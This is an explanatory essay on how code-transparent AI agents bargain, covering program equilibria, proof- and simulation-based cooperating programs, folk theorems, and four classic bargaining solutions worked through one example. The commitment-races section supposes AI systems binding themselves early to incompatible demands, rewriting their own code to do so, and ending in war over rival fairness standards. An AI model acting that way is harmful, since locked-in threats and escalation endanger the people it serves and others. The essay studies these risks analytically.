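# Which Division of Surplus Should Mutually Transparent AI Agents Converge On?

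## What is being divided, and what does it mean for agents to be transparent?

In game theory, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two agents can both gain by reaching an agreement but disagree about which of the possible agreements is best. Economists have studied such problems between traders, firms and states since the nineteenth century. A smaller literature, dating from the early 2000s, covers how bargaining changes when the bargainers are computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program can make conditional promises that the other can check in advance, which removes one familiar obstacle to cooperation but doesn't settle how the two should share what cooperation produces.

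*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a variant of a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two agents choose between two concerts at the same time. If both choose Bach, the first agent gets a payoff of 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Both agents do better by agreeing on either concert than by failing to agree, but the first prefers Bach and the second prefers Stravinsky. They could let a coin toss that both can see decide, which would give them 3 and 1.5 on average. But each agent would still prefer its favorite concert to the coin toss, so the toss is another option they could disagree about.

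The Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known problem of cooperation, is hard for a different reason. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a version in which two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does, but each does better by keeping their own space closed, whatever the other does. The programmers can easily tell which outcome to aim for, because mutual cooperation treats them alike and both prefer it to mutual refusal, but each has an incentive not to cooperate.

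Agents can more easily agree on a division when the game is symmetric, meaning that whenever they can reach the payoffs (a, b), they can also reach (b, a). This holds even when their interests conflict. If the two concerts had payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin flip would give each agent an expected payoff of 2.5, and Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial standard of welfare recommends it. With payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), "treat them alike" no longer picks out one outcome, because it could mean equal payoffs or an equal chance of one's favourite concert.

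### Payoffs, feasible sets and efficient divisions

The payoffs in these examples are utilities, numbers that represent an agent's preferences. Preferences over lotteries fix them. Give an agent's worst outcome the number 0 and its best outcome the number 1. If the agent is indifferent between some middling outcome and a lottery with a 30% chance of the best and a 70% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has utility 0.3. In general the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

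u(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B).

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, because the zero and the unit of utility are conventions, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b, for any positive a and any b (Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*).

Preferences alone therefore don't determine who gains more from a trade. In Nash's own example, two men, Bill and Jack, barter small goods without money. Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack, and Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If they swap the book for the pen, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3. But multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten would raise his gain to 30 without changing any of his choices. To say who gained more, we need some further basis for comparing the two men's utilities.

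We can plot every possible agreement as a point, with one agent's utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. The feasible set is the set of all payoff pairs that the agents can reach together. It is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, because the agents can always agree to let a lottery decide between two agreements. The disagreement point is the payoff pair that results if they reach no agreement. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) states the problem using only these two objects, a convex set S (closed and bounded) and a point s within it. Like Nash, most authors choose each agent's zero so that disagreement gives (0, 0). This fixes the zeros but leaves each agent's unit of utility arbitrary.

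The surplus is the agents' combined gain from agreeing, compared with what they would get without an agreement. A division is the pair of payoffs, one for each agent, that results from an agreement. A division is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other feasible division would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. Both concerts are efficient, and so is the coin toss between them. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one division for every bargaining problem, meaning every combination of a feasible set and a disagreement point. In the concert game, it would have to pick Bach, Stravinsky or a particular lottery between them.

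Nash also gave his name to a different idea, the Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies such that neither agent can do better by changing only its own. "Both choose Bach" and "both choose Stravinsky" are both equilibria, because an agent that switched alone would get nothing. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual refusal. An equilibrium is stable in the sense that it would hold once both agents expected it. When several efficient outcomes are stable in this sense and the agents rank them differently, stability does not determine which one they should choose. Stastny and colleagues define a bargaining problem as exactly this situation.

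### Focal points

People nevertheless settle on one outcome among many, often without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an outcome that people expect each other to choose because it stands out to both. He asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. A large share chose the clock at the information desk of Grand Central Station, and, according to the American Economic Association, many chose noon as the time.

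Grand Central is no better a place to meet than a hundred others. In an interview with Steelman (2005), in *Thomas Schelling*, Schelling traced the answer to the respondents' habits. Many were students at a time when New England's colleges were mostly for men only or for women only, so couples met in New York, where their trains ran to Grand Central. He added that students almost never give that answer any more. A focal point therefore depends on the background the parties happen to share, and it can disappear when that background changes.

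Schelling thought that the same mechanism operates in bargaining, where interests conflict. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) recounts one of the original examples. Two army commanders would each rather stop their advance than fight, but they cannot talk. A river or a ridge is an obvious place to stop. Stopping there may give one army more or better land, which the other commander may resent. Each still has reason to stop there, because each expects the other to do the same and the alternative is a battle.

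The river is a feature of the surroundings, unrelated to how much each side gets. Isoni and colleagues distinguish such cues, which they call label-based, from payoff-based cues such as an equal split or the largest total. Payoff-based cues can favor different outcomes. In the concert game, Stravinsky stands out because both agents get 2, and Bach stands out because its payoffs of 4 and 1 have a larger total.

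### What one agent can read in another

In this literature, agents are transparent if each can read the program that will act for the other before choosing its own action. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls such agents open-source and includes human institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws. The idea relies on a point Tennenholtz takes from John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare with other files. A program can therefore contain an instruction such as "accept this division if the other program will accept it too". This instruction is a binding commitment as well as a statement of intent, because the program that contains it is the program that acts. This assumes that the code shown is the code that will run, which someone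 has to verify.

Full transparency is an idealisation. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) described it as out of reach for the systems of that time and studied it as an upper bound on how well agents could cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) finds that in most practical settings agents still have only partial access to one another. An agent may be able to query a deployed model without seeing its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), or may know only that they both come from the same model family.

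Even with complete access to a program, how much a reader learns depends on what the program contains. It contains at least a decision rule, which determines what the agent will do in each circumstance, including how it will respond to each program it might meet. Conditional commitment requires only this rule. But the program may not include the reasons for the rule. If a line of code rejects any offer below 3, the reader knows that an offer of 2.9 will fail, but not whether 2.9 is worse for the agent than no agreement or the programmer simply chose 3 as a tough opening position.

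To settle that, the reader would need the agent's utility function, which many programs do not contain in legible form. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* therefore treats it as an extra assumption that a transparent agent's goals are also written down compactly. The assumption matters for fair division because a rule that compares the two agents' gains cannot be applied to code that does not show what those gains are.

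An agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true about the world, including facts that only it knows, and they affect what it expects to get if the talks fail. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries in dispute over a territory. The first does not know whether the second's army is strong or weak. The second could let inspectors in, but they would also discover where its defences are weakest, and the first could then attack there. So the second keeps its secret. If the first thinks a strong army sufficiently unlikely, it offers too little, and the two go to war when the army is in fact strong. Earlier work on games between programs avoided this problem by assuming that the players had no private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton drop that assumption and propose programs that disclose private information only to a counterpart whose own program meets agreed conditions. The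 Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* likewise lists credible commitment and credible disclosure as separate abilities, and suggests that an AI agent might let its counterpart inspect copies of it.

But if the code reveals each agent's rule, utilities and beliefs, the agents are in much the same position as the idealised bargainers in Nash's 1950 article, who have "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". Nash still had to impose further conditions to derive a single division.

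### The four-division example

*Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues, 1993) reports a laboratory experiment that uses a feasible set designed so that four well-known bargaining solutions give four different answers. The set is the convex hull of seven points, which is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. Three of the points lie on the axes, at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 5). The table below gives the other four points.

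Payoffs are lottery tickets, each adding one percentage point to a player's chance of winning $10. A player who cares only about the chance of winning values tickets in proportion to their number, so the number of tickets can serve as utility. The disagreement point is (0, 0). Player I can get up to 10 tickets, but player II can get at most 5.

The four corners in the table are the ones in contention.

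| Division (player I, player II) | Player I's ranking | Player II's ranking | Tickets player II loses per ticket player I gains, on the way from the corner before |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.1, 4.1) | 4th | 1st | 0.22 |
| (6.8, 3.4) | 3rd | 2nd | 0.26 |
| (8.4, 2.9) | 2nd | 3rd | 0.31 |
| (9.9, 2.1) | 1st | 4th | 0.53 |

The right-hand column shows why all four are efficient. The outer edge of the set runs from (0, 5), the best point for player II, to (10, 0). Moving along it, player II loses 0.22 tickets for each ticket player I gains. This rate rises to 0.53, and then to 21 on the short last stretch from (9.9, 2.1) to (10, 0). Because the edge always slopes down, neither player can gain from any point on it without the other losing. This includes the points between the corners, so there are infinitely many efficient divisions.

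The two players rank the four corners in opposite orders. From (4.1, 4.1) to (9.9, 2.1), player I's payoff more than doubles and player II's falls by almost half. A coin toss between these two extremes isn't a good compromise, as it was with the concerts. It would give an average of (7.0, 3.1), but both players do better at (7.1, 3.3), which is also feasible.

Which division looks equal depends on the units used to measure each player's payoff. In tickets, it is (4.1, 4.1). If we count player II's payoff in half-tickets, which is allowed because the scale of utility is arbitrary, the four corners become (4.1, 8.2), (6.8, 6.8), (8.4, 5.8) and (9.9, 4.2), and the division that looks equal is the one that was (6.8, 3.4). Binmore and colleagues could justify a common unit in their laboratory because every subject played both roles, and a ticket gave the same chance of winning the same $10 in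 either role. Two programs that act for different owners may have no such unit.

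## Why does reading each other's source code not settle the division?

Suppose each player in the four-division example sends a program to bargain on its behalf, and the programs can read each other. Neither player then has to worry that the other will break a promise. But when the programs can read each other, almost every division can be a stable agreement, and the players still have to settle on the same one.

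### How a program game works

A program game starts from an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and adds a stage before it. Each player writes a program and submits it without seeing the other player's. Each program then receives the text of the other as its input, runs, and outputs an action in the original game. The players get the payoffs for that pair of actions. If the programs are p₁ and p₂, player i's payoff is

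Uᵢ(p₁, p₂) = uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

where p₁(p₂) is the action that the first program outputs after reading the second. The rules admit only programs that are sure to finish running. Almost anything that turns a text into an action can count as a program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, include prompts that people write for a language model to interpret.

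A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program against the same opposing program. Tennenholtz showed that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be such an equilibrium, using a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If both players submit Tennenholtz's program, each gets 3. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Unlike in the ordinary game, switching to defection here also changes the other player's action.

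Mutual reading adds this equilibrium without removing the old one. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium of the program game, played by two programs that ignore their input. Two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this hardly matters, because both players prefer the cooperative pair.

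### Programs that cooperate with more than their own copies

The one-line program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one programmer adds a comment, which has no effect on how the code runs, the two versions defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues predicted that a population of such programs would be in "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of them all in advance.

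Barasz and colleagues' program, FairBot, searches for a proof instead of comparing texts. It cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No program can exploit it, as long as the axioms prove only true statements. The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will.

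The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P itself. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If there is a proof of P, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. The system can verify this reasoning by examining the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P, and both programs cooperate.

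A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Critch and colleagues show that the result still holds for programs that stop after checking every proof up to some large length. They asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics what such programs would do, and around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect. Duclaux and colleagues have since written the theory of these limited programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

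The other repair is to run the opponent's program and see what it does. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this regress with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its action. When two such programs meet and ε is 0.1, the chain of simulations contains ten programs on average. The last one cooperates, the one before it copies that action, and so on back to the first. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

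A program that always defects can exploit the chance of unconditional cooperation. It gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3ε on average. With ε at 0.1 that is 1.3, well below the 3 from cooperation, and defection becomes the better choice only when ε exceeds 2/3. Cooper and colleagues see a practical advantage in simulation over proofs, since one can run a large neural network even though it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output.

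These approaches also work with each other. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld proves that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot and, for suitable settings, with two other proof-searching programs, whereas the copy-checking program cooperates with none of them. So programs can cooperate even when their authors have never met and used different methods. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma these authors all want their programs to reach the same outcome, so the proofs and simulations only have to handle differences in how the programs are written.

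### What the folk theorems allow

In game theory, a folk theorem is a result that identifies all the payoffs players can get in equilibrium. The best-known ones are about repeated games, where players can punish each other in later rounds. Tennenholtz proved one for program games, which players play only once. A pair of payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

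- It is feasible, meaning that some pair of strategies produces it. In Tennenholtz's version, the players may randomise, but only independently of each other.
- It is individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least its minimax payoff. This is the most a player can get when the other is doing everything possible to hold its payoff down.

For player 1, the minimax payoff is

v₁ = min over s₂ of max over a₁ of u₁(a₁, s₂),

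where s₂ is the other player's strategy, possibly a random one, and a₁ is player 1's best reply to it.

The proof generalises the one-line program. For any target that meets both conditions, there is a program that plays its part of the target if the other program is identical, and otherwise plays the strategy that holds the other player to its minimax payoff. If both authors submit this program, they get the target. An author who submits anything else gets at most the minimax payoff, which by the second condition is no better than the target. Conversely, no equilibrium gives a player less than its minimax payoff, because that player could always do better with another program.

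The restriction to independent randomising matters in the concert game from the previous section, where the players might want one coin toss to decide between Bach and Stravinsky. If each tossed its own coin, they would often end up at different concerts. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) removes the restriction and shows that, for any two-player game with finitely many actions, a single set of commitment devices can produce every individually rational pair of payoffs in equilibrium, including those that require a joint lottery. The devices are voluntary, so a player can also choose to play the original game without committing.

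Each player's device names a target, a fallback action and a number between 0 and 1. If both name the same target, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part, and use the result to draw the actions. For example, if one player picks 0.7 and the other 0.6, the result is 0.3. A player who picks its number at random makes the result random whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the lottery. If the targets differ, each player uses its fallback action, which in equilibrium holds the other to its minimax payoff. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, a joint lottery raises the best equal payoffs from 3⅛ each with independent randomising to 5 each.

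It is harder for programs that don't rely on exact copies to reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Cooper and colleagues design simulating programs that can reach any feasible pair of payoffs in which each player gets strictly more than its minimax payoff, provided that the programs share a source of random numbers. They also prove that simulating programs without a shared source cannot reach all the payoffs in the theorem.

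### Two equilibria that do not fit together

To apply this to the four-division example, we need a rule for how the players reach an agreement. Binmore and colleagues used a game that Nash had proposed, in which each player demands a number of tickets without knowing the other's demand. If the two demands are feasible together, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. (The experiment blurred the edge of the feasible set slightly, which we can ignore here.)

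Each player's minimax payoff in this game is 0, because player I can hold player II to 0 by demanding 10, and player II can hold player I to 0 by demanding 5. Nobody can get less than 0, so every feasible division is individually rational and is a program equilibrium. This includes wasteful divisions such as (3, 3), which is not an equilibrium in the demand game without programs because either player could ask for more and get it. All the efficient divisions are already equilibria in that game, so letting the players read each other's programs makes choosing a division slightly harder by adding inefficient equilibria.

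Consider two programs, each of which can play either role.

- Program A: if the other program is identical to this one, demand 6.8 as player I or 3.4 as player II. Otherwise demand 10 as player I or 5 as player II.
- Program B: if the other program is identical to this one, demand 8.4 as player I or 2.9 as player II. Otherwise demand 10 as player I or 5 as player II.

If both authors submit program A, they get (6.8, 3.4). If player II's author switched to another program, perhaps one that asks for 4, player I's copy of A would detect the different text and demand 10, so player II would get nothing instead of 3.4. If player I's author switched, player II's copy would demand 5, and player I would get nothing instead of 6.8. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. The same argument applies to two copies of program B, where player I would lose 8.4 tickets by switching and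 player II would lose 2.9.

Player I prefers the equilibrium with program B, and player II prefers the one with program A. If each player submits the program from its preferred equilibrium, the texts differ, player I demands 10, player II demands 5, and both get nothing.

| | Player II submits A | Player II submits B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player I submits A** | (6.8, 3.4) | (0, 0) |
| **Player I submits B** | (0, 0) | (8.4, 2.9) |

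This table has the same structure as the concert game. The people writing the programs still have a bargaining problem, but it is over programs instead of tickets.

The players would fail to agree even without the punishments. If player I's program always demanded 8.4 and player II's always demanded 3.4, the result would still be (0, 0), because a player I who gets 8.4 leaves at most 2.9. Replacing the comparison of texts with a search for proofs would not help either. Suppose player I's program demands 8.4 if it can prove that the other will demand no more than 2.9, and otherwise demands 10. Player II's program demands 3.4 if it can prove that the other will demand no more than 6.8, and otherwise demands 5. Neither proof exists, because both statements are false, so the programs demand 10 and 5 and the players get nothing, even if the programs can analyse each other perfectly.

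### Why a program cannot simply adapt

Each author has to choose a program before seeing the other's. The programs then read each other and carry out the instructions they already have. Those instructions could be flexible, however. Player II's program might work out what player I's will demand and then ask for the most that is compatible with it. If player I's program demands 8.4, player II's would ask for 2.9 rather than get nothing.

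Player I's author may expect player II's program to adapt. The best program against such an opponent always demands 9.9, which leaves player II with 2.1, or demands slightly more. By adapting, player II avoids every clash with a fixed demand but lets player I choose the division. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Barasz and colleagues designed a program called PrudentBot to exploit this kind of leniency. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore defects against a program that cooperates with everyone.

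If each program only adapts its demand to the other's, there may be no pair of demands that fits both programs. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which sensible program authors fail to agree. Two people have AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 and 3 respectively, and a third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. An author might well submit a program that insists on its owner's favourite slot unless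 the opponent is certain to insist on the other. This program gets its owner's favourite slot against any opponent that gives way and avoids a clash with one that never does. But if each author thinks the other is likely enough to submit this program, each does best to submit one that always insists, so both do and the meeting never takes place.

Each author made the best choice given its beliefs, but the beliefs were wrong. The folk theorems do not cover such cases, because in an equilibrium each author's program is the best reply to the one the other actually submits. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore do not assume equilibrium, and they study programs that can renegotiate after a clash.

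The players could also talk beforehand. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria "still require a high degree of coordination", and compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a very large number of possible contracts, where the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think that a buyer and seller who can talk, even without making binding promises, are fairly likely to manage this. That seems right when the main difficulty is finding the same contract. In the four-division example, however, player I can announce that it will sign only the contract for (8.4, 2.9), and player II can announce the same about (6.8, 3.4). Each then knows what the other wants, but an announcement gives the other player no reason to give way unless it is believable.

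### Commitment races

A player could make its announcement believable by committing first. Suppose player I's program is final and demands 9.9, and player II can read it before writing its own. Player II can then accept 2.1 or get nothing. Being able to read the code hurts player II here, because player II can no longer act as though it did not know about the demand.

If two agents each try to commit first, both may end up committed to incompatible demands. Suppose two AI systems want the same resource, and each can create a successor that is bound to demand 60% of it. Each can inspect the other's successor, but inspection takes time, so each might create its own before it has finished checking the other's. They then discover that their demands add up to 120%, and neither can withdraw. Both successors are completely transparent, but each system learns of the other's commitment too late to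 change its own.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this is a general hazard for agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to an existing commitment, however it came about, if resisting would be worse. It also has good reason to exploit the same tendency in others, so each of two such agents wants to commit first. Who counts as first depends on what each agent knows about the other when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that has learned of the other's commitment has to take it into account, so it can be better off committing while still ignorant. Both agents would do better if they learned more before committing, but each has an incentive to stop learning early.

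Kokotajlo gives an example that closely fits the four-division case. Two advanced AI systems each decide, after a little thought about game theory, to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution gives, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war. In our example, the Nash solution is (8.4, 2.9) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (6.8, 3.4). If the first system is player I, it considers 8.4 its fair share, and the second considers 3.4 its fair share. Each sees the other's claim as bullying, although neither is trying to take more than it thinks fair.

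One objection is that a system clever enough to be dangerous would foresee the danger of committing too early. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early might lead a system to do so before it had become that clever. Another objection is that people rarely get into such fights, even though they too could gain by making threats. But people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its own code, and it might have less reason to worry about its reputation. Kokotajlo does not think disaster is the default outcome and is not certain that the problem is a big one. The argument shows that agents could have an incentive to commit too early, but it does not show how often they would act on it.

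A mandatory delay before commitments become binding would help with the 60% demands, since each system could inspect the other's successor and reconsider. But it would not determine which system should lower its demand, and they might then compete to hold out until the delay ends. An agent could also adopt a policy of never giving in to unfair demands. If others know about the policy before they commit, they have less to gain from making such demands. But both systems in Kokotajlo's example have such a policy, and they go to war because their standards of fairness differ.

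## Which divisions do the main bargaining solutions pick?

The two systems in Kokotajlo's example go to war because one judges demands by the Nash solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A programmer could write either rule in a few lines of code that take a feasible set and a disagreement point and return one division. The equal-gains and utilitarian solutions, the other two rules that the four-division example separates, are just as easy to program.

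In the formulas below, x₁ and x₂ are the agents' payoffs from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs. The best payoffs, a₁ and a₂, are the most each agent could get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. In the example, d is (0, 0) and a is (10, 5).

| Solution | Formula | Division | Sum | Product | Share of best payoff (player I, player II) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
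| Equal gains | largest payoffs with x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂ | (4.1, 4.1) | 8.2 | 16.8 | 41%, 82% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | largest payoffs with (x₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂) | (6.8, 3.4) | 10.2 | 23.1 | 68%, 68% |
| Nash | largest (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) | (8.4, 2.9) | 11.3 | 24.4 | 84%, 58% |
| Utilitarian | largest x₁ + x₂ | (9.9, 2.1) | 12.0 | 20.8 | 99%, 42% |

Economists usually compare these rules by their axioms, which are properties that a rule may or may not have. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that an axiom can be read as a description of how bargainers behave or as a standard for an arbitrator to meet. A typical theorem lists a few axioms and proves that only one rule satisfies them all. All four rules use only the feasible set and the disagreement point, so a dispute over tariffs and a dispute over lottery tickets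 get the same division if both of these match.

### The Nash solution

Four axioms single out the Nash solution.

- Efficiency: the rule always picks an efficient division.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two agents' payoffs leaves the problem unchanged, the rule gives them equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one agent's utility changes the numbers but not the agreement.
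- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule picks a division from a large set, it still picks that division from any smaller set that contains it, as long as the disagreement point stays the same.

Nash did not list scale invariance as a separate assumption, because his theory of utility already implied it.

The proof that no other rule satisfies all four axioms begins by changing the units of each player's payoff so that the feasible division with the largest product becomes (1, 1). In the four-division example, that division is (8.4, 2.9), so player I's unit becomes 8.4 tickets and player II's becomes 2.9 tickets. This change multiplies every product by the same number, so (1, 1) still has the largest product.

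In these units, no feasible division has a sum above 2. Suppose there were one, (a, b), with a + b > 2. The feasible set is convex, so it would also contain every point on the line from (1, 1) to (a, b). At a fraction t of the way along that line, the product of the payoffs is

1 + t(a + b − 2) + t²(a − 1)(b − 1).

When t is small enough, the last term is negligible and the product is greater than 1. But the largest product is 1, so no such division exists. In the example, the other three corners have sums of 1.90, 1.98 and 1.90.

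The whole feasible set therefore fits inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle is symmetric, so a rule that satisfies symmetry must give the agents equal payoffs there, and the only efficient division with equal payoffs is (1, 1). The original set also contains (1, 1), so by independence the rule must pick (1, 1) there too. Scale invariance lets us convert back to tickets, where (1, 1) is (8.4, 2.9). Nash himself enclosed the set in a large square with one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, and the same argument works with that square.

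The proof also gives a way to recognise the Nash solution. No sum exceeds 2 in the new units, so no alternative raises one agent's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Moving from (8.4, 2.9) to (9.9, 2.1) raises player I's payoff by 18% and lowers player II's by 28%. Moving to (6.8, 3.4) instead raises player II's by 17% and lowers player I's by 19%.

Without symmetry, the other axioms allow a family of rules that maximise (x₁ − d₁)ᵖ(x₂ − d₂)¹⁻ᵖ. Kıbrıs interprets the weight p as player I's bargaining power. In the four-division example, weights of 0.2, 0.36, 0.5 and 0.75 give the four corners in turn, from (4.1, 4.1) to (9.9, 2.1). *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the same formula to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. The theories are the bargainers, each weighted by the person's confidence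 in it. If there are only two options, and disagreement is no better or worse for each theory than the option it likes less, the formula selects a lottery in which each theory's preferred option has a probability equal to that theory's weight.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that an agent not lose when new options become available, provided that the other agent's best payoff stays the same. The only rule that satisfies these four axioms gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain. On a graph, the solution is the point where a straight line from the disagreement point to (a₁, a₂), which is usually out of reach, meets the edge of the feasible set. In the example, the line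 from (0, 0) to (10, 5) meets the edge at (6.8, 3.4).

Unlike Nash's proof, which shrinks a larger set, this one starts from a smaller set and enlarges it. We choose units in which each player's best payoff is 1, so (6.8, 3.4) becomes (0.68, 0.68). We start with the region whose corners are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.68, 0.68) and (0, 1). This region is symmetric, so the rule picks (0.68, 0.68) by symmetry and efficiency. We then add the rest of the feasible set. Each player's best payoff is still 1, so by monotonicity neither player can now get less than 0.68. The rule must still pick (0.68, 0.68), because it is also efficient in the full set and so no other division gives both players at least that much.

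The same pair of sets shows that the Nash solution violates individual monotonicity. On the smaller set, it also picks (6.8, 3.4). When we add the other options, it moves to (8.4, 2.9), so player II loses half a ticket even though neither player's best possible payoff has changed.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates independence. Suppose a cap prevents player I from getting more than 8.4 tickets. The original division, (6.8, 3.4), is still available, but the solution now picks about (6.0, 3.6) because player I's best payoff has fallen from 10 to 8.4. The Nash solution stays at (8.4, 2.9).

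### The equal-gains solution

The equal-gains solution increases both agents' payoffs by the same amount until they reach the edge of the feasible set. Binmore and colleagues note that in their set it coincides with the philosopher John Rawls's maximin criterion, which makes the worse-off party as well off as possible. The worse-off party gets 4.1 under this rule, compared with 3.4, 2.9 and 2.1 under the others.

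The axioms that single out the egalitarian solution come from Kalai (1977), *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. The main one is strong monotonicity, which says that no agent loses when the feasible set grows, even if the agents' best possible payoffs change. Kıbrıs combines it with symmetry and weaker versions of two of Nash's axioms. Under the first, translation invariance, changing the zero of an agent's utility doesn't affect the division, but changing its unit can. The second, weak efficiency, excludes a division only if some alternative would make both agents better off.

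The proof starts with the square whose opposite corners are the disagreement point, (0, 0), and (4.1, 4.1). The square is symmetric, so the rule must pick (4.1, 4.1) when the square is the feasible set. The full feasible set contains the square, so by strong monotonicity the rule must give each player at least 4.1 in the full set. No other feasible division does that, so the rule must pick (4.1, 4.1) there too.

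The rule satisfies only weak efficiency because the edge of a feasible set can be flat. Suppose player I can get anything up to 6 and player II anything up to 3, whatever the other gets. The rule picks (3, 3), although player I could get 6 without reducing player II's payoff.

It also needs a common unit for the two agents' payoffs. If player II's payoff is measured in half-tickets, it picks the division that was (6.8, 3.4) in the original units. A rule that gives one agent a fixed multiple of the other's gain is called a proportional solution, and the multiple acts as an exchange rate between their utilities. Kalai showed that these rules also follow from a condition on negotiating in stages. The condition is that if the agents first bargain over some of the options, then use that agreement as the disagreement point when they bargain over all of them, they reach the same result as in a single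 round.

### The utilitarian solution

The utilitarian solution picks the division with the largest sum of payoffs. In the four-division set that is (9.9, 2.1), the corner beyond which player II loses more than one ticket for each ticket player I gains. This rule also depends on the unit. If player II's payoff is counted in half-tickets, the four sums are 12.3, 13.6, 14.2 and 14.1, so the rule instead picks the division that is (8.4, 2.9) in tickets.

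Lahiri's *Revealed Preference and Utilitarianism in Multiattribute Choice Problems* characterises the rule by properties much like Nash's, with shift invariance in place of scale invariance. Shift invariance means that adding a constant to all of an agent's possible payoffs adds the same constant to what the agent gets. Nash's argument then works with a shift instead of a change of units. Subtracting 3.9 from player I's payoffs and adding 3.9 to player II's moves (9.9, 2.1) to (6, 6). The payoffs in every feasible division still sum to at most 12, so the set fits inside a large symmetric triangle with one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 12. The rule picks (6, 6) from the triangle by symmetry and efficiency, and from the smaller set by independence. Undoing the shift gives (9.9, 2.1).

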